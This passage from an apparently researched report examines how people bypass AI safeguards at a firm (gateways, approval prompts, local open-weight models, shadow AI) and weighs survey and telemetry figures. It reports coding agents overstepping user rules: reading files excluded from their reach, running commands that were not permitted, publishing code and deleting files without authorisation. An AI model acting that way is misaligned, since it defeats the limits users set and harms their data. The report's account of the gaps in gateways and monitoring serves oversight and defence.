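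File exclusions can also be lost when a developer changes editors. Cursor users can use a .cursorignore file to list files that its agent should leave alone. Other products may not read this file, so a developer who switches should assume that the exclusions no longer apply until they set them again. An instruction file stored with the code remains in the project, but it helps only if the new editor reads it. Even then, it doesn't prevent the model from acting against the instructions.

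The gateway connection may not carry over between products from the same vendor. The terminal version of Claude Code reads the gateway's address from environment variables or its settings file, but Anthropic's desktop app ignores both and has its own configuration. The VS Code extension checks for a credential in VS Code's settings before it starts. Claude Code in Slack and in Anthropic's cloud sessions can't use the gateway at all, and Anthropic advises organisations not to enable them for users whose traffic must stay on it. A developer at the firm could configure the terminal correctly and still bypass the gateway by opening the desktop app.

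However, users can sometimes change editors and keep the same agent. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) says that Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and a version of Claude's agent run inside the company's code editors, and that users can add dozens of others. Some of the agent's rules may then still apply. For example, Anthropic says that values in Claude Code's settings file reach the process that its VS Code extension starts. An administrator would have to check each combination of editor and agent.

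The rules can also fail when the user changes neither the endpoint nor the editor. Akhond and colleagues collected posts from January 2023 to March 2026, used a language model to find 3,801 that might concern security or privacy in AI coding tools, then read them all and kept 446. Of the 297 posts about security, about 49 (16.5%) described a tool that broke a rule the user had set. In one, Cursor accessed files excluded by .cursorignore through the file system. In others, the tool ran a command that wasn't on the user's list of permitted commands or, occasionally, published code to GitHub after being told never to.

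These complaints come from people who chose to post, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Cursor accounts for 130 of the posts, but it is also one of the most discussed tools on Reddit. Akhond and colleagues tried to reproduce one complaint, about GitHub Copilot and a password file that its user had put off limits. After two rounds of debugging a database connection, Copilot read the file and tried to change it. A user may therefore lose less by leaving an editor than its settings page suggests.

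Some of the precautions suggested in the replies depend on the product. Of the 1,318 comments with a practical suggestion, 345 recommended tightening the tool's own settings. This was the most common suggestion, but a developer must repeat the work in every new editor. Checking the generated code by hand (239 comments) and keeping it under version control (232) work with any editor, because they apply to the code. They can catch or undo a bad change, but they can't retrieve customer records that an agent has already sent out.

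### Approval prompts as a setting

An approval prompt stops an agent until the user allows an action. In all four products that Fu and colleagues tested, the user can switch to a mode without these prompts. The gateway stays connected and its log stays intact, so the firm would still see the model's requests to run commands, but a person would no longer have the chance to refuse a command before it runs.

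It is unclear how many developers work this way. Fu and colleagues write that most users run coding agents in the most autonomous mode, but they cite earlier papers for this and did not measure it themselves. By contrast, Stack Overflow's survey *Agents on a leash* (2026), in which 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025, describes agentic AI as mostly monitored at work. But monitored agents may still act without approval, since a developer can switch off the prompts and watch the agent work. Respondents may also overstate how careful they are.

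Configuration files avoid that last problem. The trade publication SecurityBrief UK reports that, in an analysis by the security company UpGuard, one in five developers had given their agent unrestricted permission to delete files. Nearly 20% of the files reviewed let the agent save changes to the main code repository automatically, which skips the human review that many teams rely on. However, the files don't show whether an agent used its permissions.

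The UpGuard figures also show that approval is rarely a single on-off setting. A developer can keep approval prompts for most actions but turn them off for deletion, and could still truthfully say that prompts are on. An assessor would learn more from the share of consequential actions that a person approved before they ran, provided it covers every product the developer uses.

### How many coding tools developers use

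Product-specific rules are a bigger problem when developers use more than one product. In Snyk's scan of nearly 10,000 developer environments, 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments and 37% ran three or more. That leaves only 6% with exactly two, which is odd. Perhaps people who try a second tool soon try several, or perhaps the scan also counted tools that people had installed but no longer used. Snyk sells security products for coding agents and drew part of the sample from early adopters of one of them, so these percentages may be too high for developers in general.

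Surveys show that some developers use more than one coding agent, but they don't measure this overlap directly. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) ranks Claude Code first among coding agents at 66% and GitHub Copilot second at 59%. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 25% of that group use both. The size of the group is uncertain because Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses overall but only about 14,400 to its question on attitudes to AI.

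JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found lower shares than Stack Overflow did, with 39% using Claude Code at work, 21% Copilot, 16% Codex and 12% Cursor. JetBrains weighted its results to represent developers worldwide, whereas Stack Overflow's percentages probably cover only people who use coding agents. In the JetBrains survey, 31% of developers named Claude Code as the tool they used most. The other 8% who use it at work presumably use another AI tool more, so at least 8% of developers use two or more tools. The true figure must be higher, because this calculation leaves out people who use Claude Code most but also use another tool.

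The tools in use also change quickly. Use of Codex rose from 3% to 16% between January and the middle of the year, while use of Cursor fell from 18% to 12%. An organisation that connected its developers' editors to a gateway in January would have needed to connect a different set by July.

### Owning several tools and avoiding a control

These figures don't show that developers switch tools to escape a safeguard. Snyk counted environments and did not ask why people had them. A developer may use one tool for quick edits and another for long tasks, and an employer may have approved both. JetBrains even offers a preview product for combining several agents in one workflow.

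For the firm, however, the exposure doesn't depend on motive. Suppose it has 200 developers who resemble Snyk's sample. Then 12 have exactly two environments and 74 have at least three, so these 86 people have at least 246 environments. If the firm has connected only one per person, at least 160 remain outside the gateway. If it has connected them all, none do, however many editors each person opens in a day.

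To show that a developer avoided oversight on purpose, an investigator would need to know which tools the firm had approved and connected to its gateway, and what happened just before the developer switched tools. Suppose the gateway blocks a prompt containing customer records at 10:00, and the developer sends the same records through an unconnected editor at 10:05. That sequence would be fairly strong evidence of intent, but the gateway's log would contain only the block at 10:00.

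## What is lost when the model runs on the user's own machine?

Running a model on a laptop removes every safeguard that examines model requests on the network or at the provider, but safeguards that limit what the agent does can remain. Because the prompts stay on the laptop, an employee may choose a local model to protect the firm's data.

### How a local runtime works

A trained language model consists mostly of a large set of numbers called weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers, while developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish weights that anyone can download. A local runtime is a program that loads these open weights into memory on the user's computer and runs the model there.

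Canale and Soulis give Ollama and LM Studio as examples of local runtimes. The runtime starts a server that other programs on the same computer can reach, and an AI client uses that server as it would a remote provider. Suppose the developer at the imaginary firm of 1,000 people again asks an agent to repair an import script and includes customer records as test data. The client sends the prompt to the local server and runs any tool calls on the laptop as before. The only setting that changes is the endpoint address, which now points to the laptop.

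Once the weights are on the laptop, the model needs no internet connection. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers from the US company Thinking Machines Lab took a laptop onto a plane, put it in airplane mode, and had their new model build a playable flight simulator in a few minutes.

### What disappears

A provider can screen prompts and replies with classifiers (programs that detect likely misuse) and suspend accounts. Neither safeguard works if no provider receives the request. The developer of an open-weight model also can't recall copies that people have downloaded, even after discovering a serious problem.

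The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but this protection varies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not block offensive cyber tasks in government tests. Users may also be free to retrain a model. Faisal (2026) reports in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* that Inkling 2 Mini's licence allows this without a special agreement.

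A request to a local model never reaches the network, so the firm's gateway receives nothing and forced egress can't block the request. Canale and Soulis write that the network "does not see local models at all". Forced egress could encourage local use, because a local model would be the only unapproved one that still worked in the office.

### What can remain

| Safeguard | After a switch to a local model |
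|---|---|
| Provider's classifiers and account suspension | Gone |
| Firm's gateway for model requests | Gone |
| Forced egress | Can't block model requests, but still blocks the agent's other connections |
| Gateway for tool calls | Still works if the client stays connected to it |
| AI client's permission checks | Still work if the user keeps the same client and settings |
| Operating-system limits | Still work |
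| Software inventory | Can list a runtime with an installer, but may miss a home-made script |
| Checks at the protected resource | Still work |

The lower half of the table still applies because the agent still has to act. All 15 paths that Toyoda and colleagues listed begin after the model makes its decision, so they are the same wherever the model runs. If the firm has a gateway for tool calls and the developer changes only the model, the gateway can still check the same calls.

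Some of the advice that Akhond and colleagues found on Reddit works with any model. One developer suggested running the agent under a separate user account with no access to sensitive files. Another, replying to a report that an agent had tried to delete a home folder, recommended a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the main system. In total, 105 comments recommended some form of sandboxing, which means running code in an isolated environment. These limits can stop a local agent from deleting the wrong folder, but a user with administrator rights can remove them.

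A protected database can still reject a change and record the attempt. But if the agent uses the developer's credential, the record may not show whether the developer or the agent made the request. The database also can't protect customer records the developer has already copied to the laptop.

The client may keep a history too. One Reddit user complained that Claude Code stored every message as plain text in a file on their computer. Such a file could help an investigator, but it is a weak safeguard because the user can delete it.

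### Which models fit on a laptop

The main hardware limit is memory, because the runtime normally has to hold all the weights there. A short formula gives the approximate minimum:

**memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight / 8**

Developers often store each of a model's weights, also called parameters, in 16 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits reduces the memory they need to a quarter. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B has 27 billion parameters, so it needs 27 billion × 16 / 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54GB, at 16 bits and 13.5GB at 4 bits. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) lists the 4-bit version at 15GB and estimates that such rounding typically lowers this type of model's result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score, by one to three points.

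The table applies the formula to six models. The size of Inkling-Small comes from a converted version by a Hugging Face user, olka-fi, in *Inkling-Small-MXFP4*, and the parameter count of Kimi K3 comes from scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

| Model | Parameters | Bits per weight | Formula | Reported size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | Mostly 4 | 13.2GB | About 20GB | Laptop with 32GB |
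| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 4 | 13.5GB | 15GB | Laptop with 32GB |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 4 | 58.5GB | 63GB | Laptop with 128GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | Mostly about 2 | 71GB | 80.8GB | Laptop with 128GB |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | Mostly 4 | 138GB | 163GB | Server |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400GB | – | Large server |

The reported sizes are larger than the formula's results partly because developers keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. In Inkling-Small, olka-fi rounded about 95% of the weights and left the rest at 16 bits. A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing, which matters for agents because their prompts fill up with code and tool results. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* notes that generation slows by 30% to 50% on recent MacBooks beyond about 10,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words).

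Speed depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token. A 4-bit model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters has to read about 40GB from memory per token, which limits a top MacBook to between 8 and 12 tokens a second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token and reaches 40 to 60 tokens a second, although all 117 billion still have to fit in memory.

The formula may overestimate the memory that some models need. Edge0 (2026) reports that its 145-billion-parameter model runs on a compatible laptop with a peak of 29GB of memory, whereas the formula gives 72.5GB at 4 bits. If the whole model were in memory, 29GB would allow only 1.6 bits per weight, so perhaps the software keeps some weights on disk until it needs them. If other developers can do the same, more models that now need a server could run on laptops.

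### How capable local models are

Local models have improved quickly on hardware with the same amount of memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares the best open-weight models that fit on a MacBook Pro with 128GB of memory. The top index score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and is less than a fifth of the size of the top model, so the most expensive laptop offered little advantage. These scores come from full-precision versions run on servers, and the local versions would score slightly lower.

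Newer models can do a lot of programming. Thinking Machines Lab reports that its Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026, solves 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering benchmark. Kimi K3, with about 100 times as many parameters, solves 69% of DeepSWE, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026). The two tests may have used different versions of the benchmark or different agent software, so the gap is approximate.

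Most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones concern models that need a server. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks models can complete. According to 凤凰网, the newest estimate, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the end of November, is two to five months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI tested one model on its own set of benchmarks, which may explain much of the difference.

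The lag is longer for models that run on personal hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models running on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. The estimate is over a year old, but about a year still seems a reasonable guess for the lag on a good laptop.

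A lag of this size does little to reduce ordinary workplace risks. An agent doesn't need a leading model to delete a folder or email customer records to the wrong person, and a weaker model may well make more such mistakes. The lag matters more for the most dangerous abilities. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models. Laptop models are probably weaker still. For now, someone who wants the strongest cyber abilities has to use a provider that can monitor what they do, but similar abilities may reach laptops about a year later.

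### How common local models are at work

It is unclear how many employees run local models. A scan of developer environments like Snyk's could answer the question, but Snyk counted coding tools and tool servers, not local runtimes.

Hugging Face's download records cover far more activity but don't identify workplaces. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article by 华尔街见闻 about the site's summer report, states that among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. The popularity of tiny models is weak evidence that people run agents locally, because many such models only classify or search text. The counts also include downloads by servers and automated systems, and a person who downloads a model once may use it every day or never.

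Mozilla estimates that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use. That figure combines models running on laptops with those that companies host on servers, so it doesn't measure how much AI use bypasses gateways and providers.

The example firm could at least estimate an upper limit on how many of its staff run a capable model locally. If 200 of its 1,000 laptops have 32GB of memory or more, at most 200 could comfortably run a model like Inkling 2 Mini. The other 800 could run smaller models, but these would be less useful as agents. The firm would still have to check how many of the 200 have a runtime installed, and whether anyone uses it.

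### The case for local models

The confidentiality argument for local models is strong. When the developer sends customer records to a local model, no provider can read them, keep them or train on them. The firm doesn't have to rely on a provider's promises about retention, and a breach at a provider can't expose the records. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists data privacy, security and control among the reasons for adopting open-weight models.

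Developers give each other similar advice. In the Reddit study, 94 comments (7% of those with a practical suggestion) recommended a local or self-owned model to avoid sending data to outside services. A firm that treats every local runtime as an attempt to avoid oversight would therefore misjudge many of its users.

Running the model locally doesn't guarantee that data stays on the laptop, because the client may still send it out. One Reddit user inspected their network traffic and reported that VS Code was transmitting source files even though they had turned off telemetry, the automatic reporting of usage data. Another reported that the coding tool Trae repeatedly contacted domains linked to its developer, ByteDance, while idle. Akhond and colleagues did not confirm every such report. The agent's own tools can also send data out, for example by uploading a file or calling a remote service.

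Moving the model to the laptop to keep data confidential also wouldn't prevent a coding tool from deleting files there. In the same study, 28% of the posts about security described a coding tool that deleted files or folders without authorisation.

Confidentiality depends on who outside the firm can read a prompt, while oversight depends on what the firm can check or stop. The next table compares four arrangements on both.

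| Arrangement | Outsiders who can read the prompt | Record available to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, through the firm's gateway | The provider | The gateway's log |
| Provider, through a personal account | The provider | None under the firm's control |
| Local runtime | None, if the client and tools send nothing out | At most, a history on the laptop |
| Open-weight model on the firm's server, behind a gateway | None, on the same condition | The gateway's log |

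For the developer with the import script, the local runtime is better than the personal account on confidentiality and no worse on oversight. Compared with the approved route, it keeps the records away from the provider but lacks the log and the filter. The firm's own server keeps the records away from the provider and also has the log and the filter.

### Hosting an approved model

To set this up, the firm would choose an open-weight model, test a specific version and run that version on a server that accepts requests only from the gateway. Each employee would get a gateway credential, so the log would link every prompt to a person. Canale and Soulis mention LiteLLM as a gateway that organisations can host themselves, so the log could also stay within the firm.

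A server can also run a larger model than most laptops can. gmagazine reports that the 4-bit version of Inkling-Small needs at least 180GB of graphics memory, which one Nvidia B300 or two H200 data-centre chips can provide. A firm of 1,000 people would probably need more, since that minimum covers loading the model, not serving many users at once.

The firm would also take over the provider's usual work of screening for misuse, deciding when to suspend someone's access and replacing the model if a problem emerged. Its log would contain the customer records that employees include in their prompts, so the firm would need strict limits on who can read it and how long it is kept.

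The log may also show less of the reasoning of some newer models. Inkling 2 Mini passes each token through its middle layers three times, which lets it reason more while writing less. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that this matters for monitoring, because a reviewer can read only the reasoning the model writes down. The tool calls would still appear in the log.

Employees could still change the endpoint address to use a local runtime. But those who only wanted to keep customer records away from outside providers would have little reason to, especially if the firm's server ran a better model than their laptops could.

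## How often do people use AI outside approved tools?

Survey estimates of the share of workers who use AI tools without their employer's approval range from about a quarter to more than three-quarters. For office staff at large companies, a share between a quarter and a half seems most likely. One security company's records suggest that nearly half of workplace conversations with AI take place through personal accounts. But the rate of unapproved use is only loosely related to how many people bypass a safeguard.

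### The main surveys

Shadow AI means AI that people use at work outside their organisation's approved tools or rules. The largest survey to cover it is KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a public survey that researchers at Melbourne Business School led. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Only respondents with jobs answered the questions about work.

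The other well-known figures come from companies. BlackFog (2026), which sells software that stops data from leaving a company, commissioned a survey of 2,000 British and American employees. Cybernews, an online security publication, surveyed 1,003 employed Americans, and the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* and MarketingProfs reported the results. 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) covers 5,200 desk workers in six countries, and Lenovo's *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* reports on a survey of 6,000 employees in twelve countries.

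| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | What they reported | Result | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025 | Employees who use AI at work | Having "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" | 44% | Sells business advice |
| KPMG | Same | Same | Having avoided revealing their use of AI | 61% | Same |
| Cybernews | August 2025 | Employed US adults | Using AI tools for work that their employer hasn't approved | 59% | Publicised with a seller of AI platforms |
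| 1Password | 2025 | Desk workers, over a third of them in IT or security | Having used AI applications "not purchased or approved by their company" | 27% | Sells access management |
| BlackFog | November 2025 | Employees of firms with over 500 staff | Using AI tools "not sanctioned by their employer" | 49% | Sells data protection |
| Lenovo | December 2025 and January 2026 | Full-time employees of firms with at least 1,000 staff | Using AI "beyond IT oversight" | Up to a third | Sells managed devices and security |

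KPMG asked "At your work, how often have you…" and offered answers from "never" to "very often". The other wordings come from sponsors' or journalists' summaries, so the original questions may have differed.

Sampling error explains little of the spread in these estimates. If the samples were random, the margin of error would be about three percentage points for Cybernews and one for 1Password. Differences in country and year don't explain the spread either, because 1Password reports that 25% of its American respondents used unapproved AI tools, less than half the share Cybernews found in the same country and year.

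### What counts as unapproved

An employee can truthfully call a tool unapproved whether the employer has banned it, hasn't reviewed it yet, or has never heard of it. In the Cybernews survey, only 10% of employees said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI. Another 23% said it had no official policy, 16% didn't know whether it had one, and 16% said it actively encouraged shadow AI.

Among the 59% of respondents who used unapproved tools, 57% said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. That leaves about 25% of all respondents who used unapproved tools without a manager's support. For an assessor worried about concealment, the 25% is a better starting point than the 59%.

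One survey asked a broader question and got a higher figure. Resume Now's *41% of Workers Say Their Employer Has Done Nothing to Prepare Them* (2026) reports that more than three in four workers had used AI tools they "personally found and signed up for" instead of ones their employer provided or approved. Resume Now, which makes an AI tool for writing CVs, surveyed 1,020 employed Americans in May 2026. Someone who had tried a free chatbot once on a work task could answer yes, even if their company had no rules about AI.

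1Password's question seems to have been narrower, since its wording leaves out tools that a company bought without formally approving them. The report also ranks AI as the second most common form of shadow IT, after email, which suggests that respondents chose from a list of application types. People tend to tick fewer items on a list than they would confirm if asked about each one separately.

The 44% in KPMG's study measures breaches of policy with any tool. It includes employees who break the rules by pasting customer records into the company's approved assistant, but not those who use a free chatbot at a company without rules. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), a guide for businesses, nevertheless takes the figure to indicate "a significant prevalence of shadow AI". The two measures can differ even within a single survey. In 1Password's, 27% of employees had used unapproved AI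 applications, while 37% of those whose company had an AI policy said they followed it only "most of the time".

The 44% also excludes the 27% of employees who never use AI at work, so it comes to about 32% of all employees (0.73 × 44%). This includes people who said they broke the rules only "rarely". Those who broke them at least sometimes make up 31% of AI users, or about 23% of all employees.

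KPMG also found that inappropriate use was most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI (67%) and least common among those whose organisation had no policy on it (33%). These percentages appear to include uploads of company information and copyrighted material, which would explain how employees without a policy could be counted. The 67% is high partly because any use breaches a ban.

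### Who answers, and how honestly

Companies that survey workers about AI seem to get respondents who use it often. In KPMG's study, 31% of employees used AI at work weekly or daily, compared with more than 70% in Lenovo's survey and 86% in BlackFog's. According to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, only 1% of Lenovo's respondents never used AI for work.

The later surveys took place a year after KPMG's fieldwork and covered only larger firms. AI use probably grew in that year, but growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses records from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai recently bought, in which only 18% of employees wrote an AI prompt in a given week. The true figure must be higher, because LayerX can't record what people do on their own phones, but it would have to be about four times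 as high to match Lenovo's. A survey with too many heavy AI users will probably overstate unapproved use as well.

Some sponsors deliberately leave out people who are unfamiliar with AI. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* draws on 3,000 office workers, all of whom had to be familiar with AI tools to take part. That is reasonable for studying how people use AI, but the results don't describe office workers in general.

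Other errors push the figures down. KPMG warns that respondents may have understated their inappropriate use to look good, even though its survey was anonymous. 1Password calls its figure for employees who download apps without approval (52%) "almost certainly an undercount", because many people don't think of browser-based tools as apps. Managers may know even less about unapproved use. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies of shadow IT, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much of it their companies have.

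Many employees also can't answer accurately because they don't know the rules. In KPMG's study, 56% of AI users had used it at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. In 1Password's survey, 11% of ordinary employees didn't know their company's AI policy, compared with 1% of IT and security staff. Another 16% of ordinary employees said their company had no policy, but only 6% of IT and security staff said so.

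Lenovo's result is the hardest to interpret. Its headline calls 70% of enterprise AI "uncontrolled", but the announcement gives no such figure. It says that more than 70% of employees use AI weekly and that up to a third operate beyond IT oversight. HRD gives the range as one-fifth to one-third, and also reports that 22% of AI users get no AI tools from their employer and 31% get no training. Those figures are close to the ends of the range, so Lenovo may have derived the range from them without asking about unapproved tools. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* describes the same people as working "outside the influence and governance of the IT function", which could include anyone whose IT department offers nothing.

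Most of the sponsors sell a remedy, so they have a reason to ask broad questions and publicise high numbers. Pressat's *The AI approval paradox* uses the Cybernews results to promote nexos.ai, an AI platform for companies. But 1Password, which also sells a remedy, published the lowest result in the table.

Two other surveys from 2026 give similar results. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* quotes an executive at Okta, which sells login systems, as saying that 52% of workers use AI tools their employer hasn't approved. It also describes a survey for the software company PagerDuty, in which 43% of office professionals had entered work correspondence into public AI tools.

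The estimate that a quarter to a half of employees use AI outside approved tools therefore depends on a judgement about which errors matter most. The lower end is close to 1Password's figure and the upper end to BlackFog's and Okta's. At the imaginary firm of 1,000 people, that is 250 to 500 employees, some of whom may only have asked a chatbot to reword an email.

Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports a nationally representative American survey that asked people what kind of account they had, not whether their employer approved of it. *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, also from Epoch AI, dates the survey to March 2026. Among employed people on free accounts, 38% used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own subscription. People evidently do a good deal of work on personal accounts, but some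 employers allow this and may offer nothing else.

### What security companies record

Telemetry doesn't depend on memory or honesty, but it covers only the organisations and devices that run the software collecting it.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines data from many contributors, collected between October 2024 and November 2025. It classes 45% of employees as regular AI users on their company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and states that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts. The year before, according to DomainTools, 72% used a non-corporate email address and 17% used a corporate address without the company's integrated login, leaving about 11% who used a corporate address with it.

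The share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 72% to 67% in a year, but the number of people using them probably rose. If the 67% applies to the 45% of employees who use AI regularly, about 30% of all employees used AI through a personal account on a company device, up from about 11% the year before (72% of 15%). These are rough estimates because Verizon pools data from different contributors, so the percentages in each calculation may not describe the same people.

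Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), makes the 45% sound worse than it is by describing it as use of "unapproved" AI. The report counts AI use, "authorized or not", so an organisation that gave every employee an approved assistant would raise the figure.

Verizon also examined records from data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive information leaving a company. In 2025, shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious action by insiders in those records, and its share had grown fourfold. People submitted source code to outside AI models more often than any other material. This suggests that developers, who are also the most likely to run agents, account for much of the problem. But the records include only incidents that the software detected, so they can't show how much source code left by routes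 it doesn't cover.

In the LayerX records that Akamai analysed, 47% of AI conversations took place under personal identities. The other 53% took place under corporate identities, but 14.4% of those used a personal subscription opened with a work email address. In total, about 55% of conversations took place outside a company licence.

A few people account for much of this activity. The average user had 36 AI conversations, while each of the top 5% had at least 144. The share of employees using personal accounts could be well below half if these heavy users mostly use personal accounts, or more than half if they mostly use company ones.

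Akamai's announcement, *Nearly Half of Enterprise AI Use Bypasses Corporate Security*, overstates the data. LayerX could count the conversations under personal identities only because its security software was recording them, so conversations outside the company's accounts were still covered by at least one safeguard.

### Scans of developers' machines

The most relevant telemetry on agents comes from Snyk's scan of developer environments, which found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP tool server installed. One in seven of those developers had at least one server with a security finding. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that Snyk used the data to support a product launch.

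An installed tool server may be one that a company approved and put on every developer's laptop. Canale and Soulis quote Snyk as finding servers "outside the centralized inventory", but a server can be missing from an inventory because nobody has updated the list. To count unapproved servers, Snyk would have to compare the servers on each machine with the employer's rules. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* describes the data as anonymised, so outsiders can't make that comparison.

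Snyk (2026) announced that most security programmes see only "roughly a third" of their organisation's AI footprint. The figure compares the models that a security team would list with all the AI components in use, which also include agent frameworks, tool servers, datasets and databases, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of AI use is unapproved. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) explains that the data came from the code repositories of 3,044 Snyk customer accounts, of which 33% showed evidence of an agent framework, an MCP server or both. The data would not include a script that an employee keeps only on a laptop.

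### Breach costs

The most widely quoted figure for the harm from shadow AI is $670,000. Canale and Soulis, citing IBM's announcement of its 2025 breach study, write that organisations with high levels of shadow AI paid that much more per breach on average. The Journal of Accountancy instead describes it as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI, compared with one caused by approved AI. If Canale and Soulis's description is correct, the figure also reflects breaches with other causes, such as a stolen password, at organisations with high levels of shadow AI.

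Such organisations may also be larger or have weaker security in general, so removing the shadow AI might not save them $670,000. In the same study, one organisation in five reported a breach involving shadow AI. IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, so this can't be the rate among all organisations.

*Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, reports that 46% of organisations secure the non-human identities in their AI workflows, such as service accounts and the keys that programs use to log in. Anyone who finds an unprotected provider key can bypass the gateway and send requests directly to the provider at the organisation's expense.

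### Unapproved use and disconnected safeguards

An employer's approval of a tool does not determine whether the tool's requests go through a safeguard. The table shows the four combinations at the example firm.

| | Requests go through the gateway | Requests go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tool | Claude Code with the gateway's address | Claude Code after a developer has removed the address |
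| Unapproved tool | A new editor in which the developer entered the gateway's address | A free chatbot in a browser |

Surveys of unapproved tools try to count the people who use those tools (the bottom row of the table). The firm needs to count everyone whose AI use bypasses its gateway (the right-hand column). A developer who removes the gateway's address from Claude Code belongs in that count, but would truthfully tell BlackFog or Cybernews that they use only approved tools.

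BlackFog's survey suggests that many people belong in the top right-hand cell. Of its respondents, 34% used free versions of tools that their company had approved. They may appear to be using approved tools, but a free account is unlikely to be connected to a company gateway. The survey also found that 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. Only 49% used unapproved tools, so at least some of those who made the connections must have used only approved ones.

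Much unapproved use also happens where the employer has no safeguard to bypass. Only 52% of Cybernews's respondents said their employer provided approved AI tools. Most of the others presumably work at companies without an AI gateway. Their unapproved use may still put data at risk, but it doesn't help estimate how often people bypass a gateway when their employer has one.

### Measuring disconnection directly

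The simplest way to directly measure the share of use that reaches the safeguard, the first term in the coverage formula, is to compare the provider's usage records for the firm's account with the gateway's log. Suppose the provider counts 100,000 requests in a week and the gateway forwarded 82,000 (invented numbers). Then 18,000 requests used the firm's credentials without going through the gateway. The firm would need to match individual requests, because automatic retries and stored answers reused by the gateway could distort the totals.

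This comparison can overstate the gateway's share of AI use because it omits requests made outside the firm's account. If the gateway holds the firm's only provider key, its total will match the provider's even if half the staff use personal accounts. Suppose that, besides the 100,000 requests on the firm's account, employees sent 40,000 through personal accounts and 10,000 to models on their own laptops. The 82,000 requests that the gateway handled would be 82% of those on the firm's account but only 55% of all 150,000.

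A provider could narrow the gap by also counting requests from personal subscriptions that employees opened with a work email address. In Akamai's data, these accounted for less than 8% of all conversations, while 47% took place under personal identities that the provider may be unable to link to an employer. Employees could volunteer their usage records, but those with something to hide would be the least likely to do so. No provider has records of local model use.

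The remaining option is to record where each AI client sends its requests on a random sample of machines, without recording the contents of those requests. If the firm sampled 200 of its 1,000 laptops and found that 24 (12%) sent requests somewhere other than the gateway, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. To estimate the share of requests instead of the share of laptops, the firm should sample developers and other heavy users separately. It would also need the history of each client's address setting to distinguish someone who removed the gateway's address from someone who never had it. Employees who know about the recording may use the gateway more than usual while it lasts, so the result would probably be an underestimate.

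## Why do people work around controls, and does blocking help?

People mostly work around controls that slow down or prevent the work their managers judge them on. Blocking unapproved tools probably reduces their use, but it also hides some of the remaining use, and the size of each effect is uncertain. Much of the research on motives predates AI and concerns shadow IT.

### Causes of shadow IT

Canale and Soulis drew their point about chief information officers from *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed 107 studies published between January 2000 and August 2018. The review also sorted the causes of shadow IT. The two most common, each in 41% of the studies, were shortcomings in the official systems and IT departments that didn't understand what business units needed. Employees' own motivation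 and the example of their peers appeared in 30%, and slow IT departments in 21%. Only 12% discussed a lack of restrictions, and 8% a lack of awareness.

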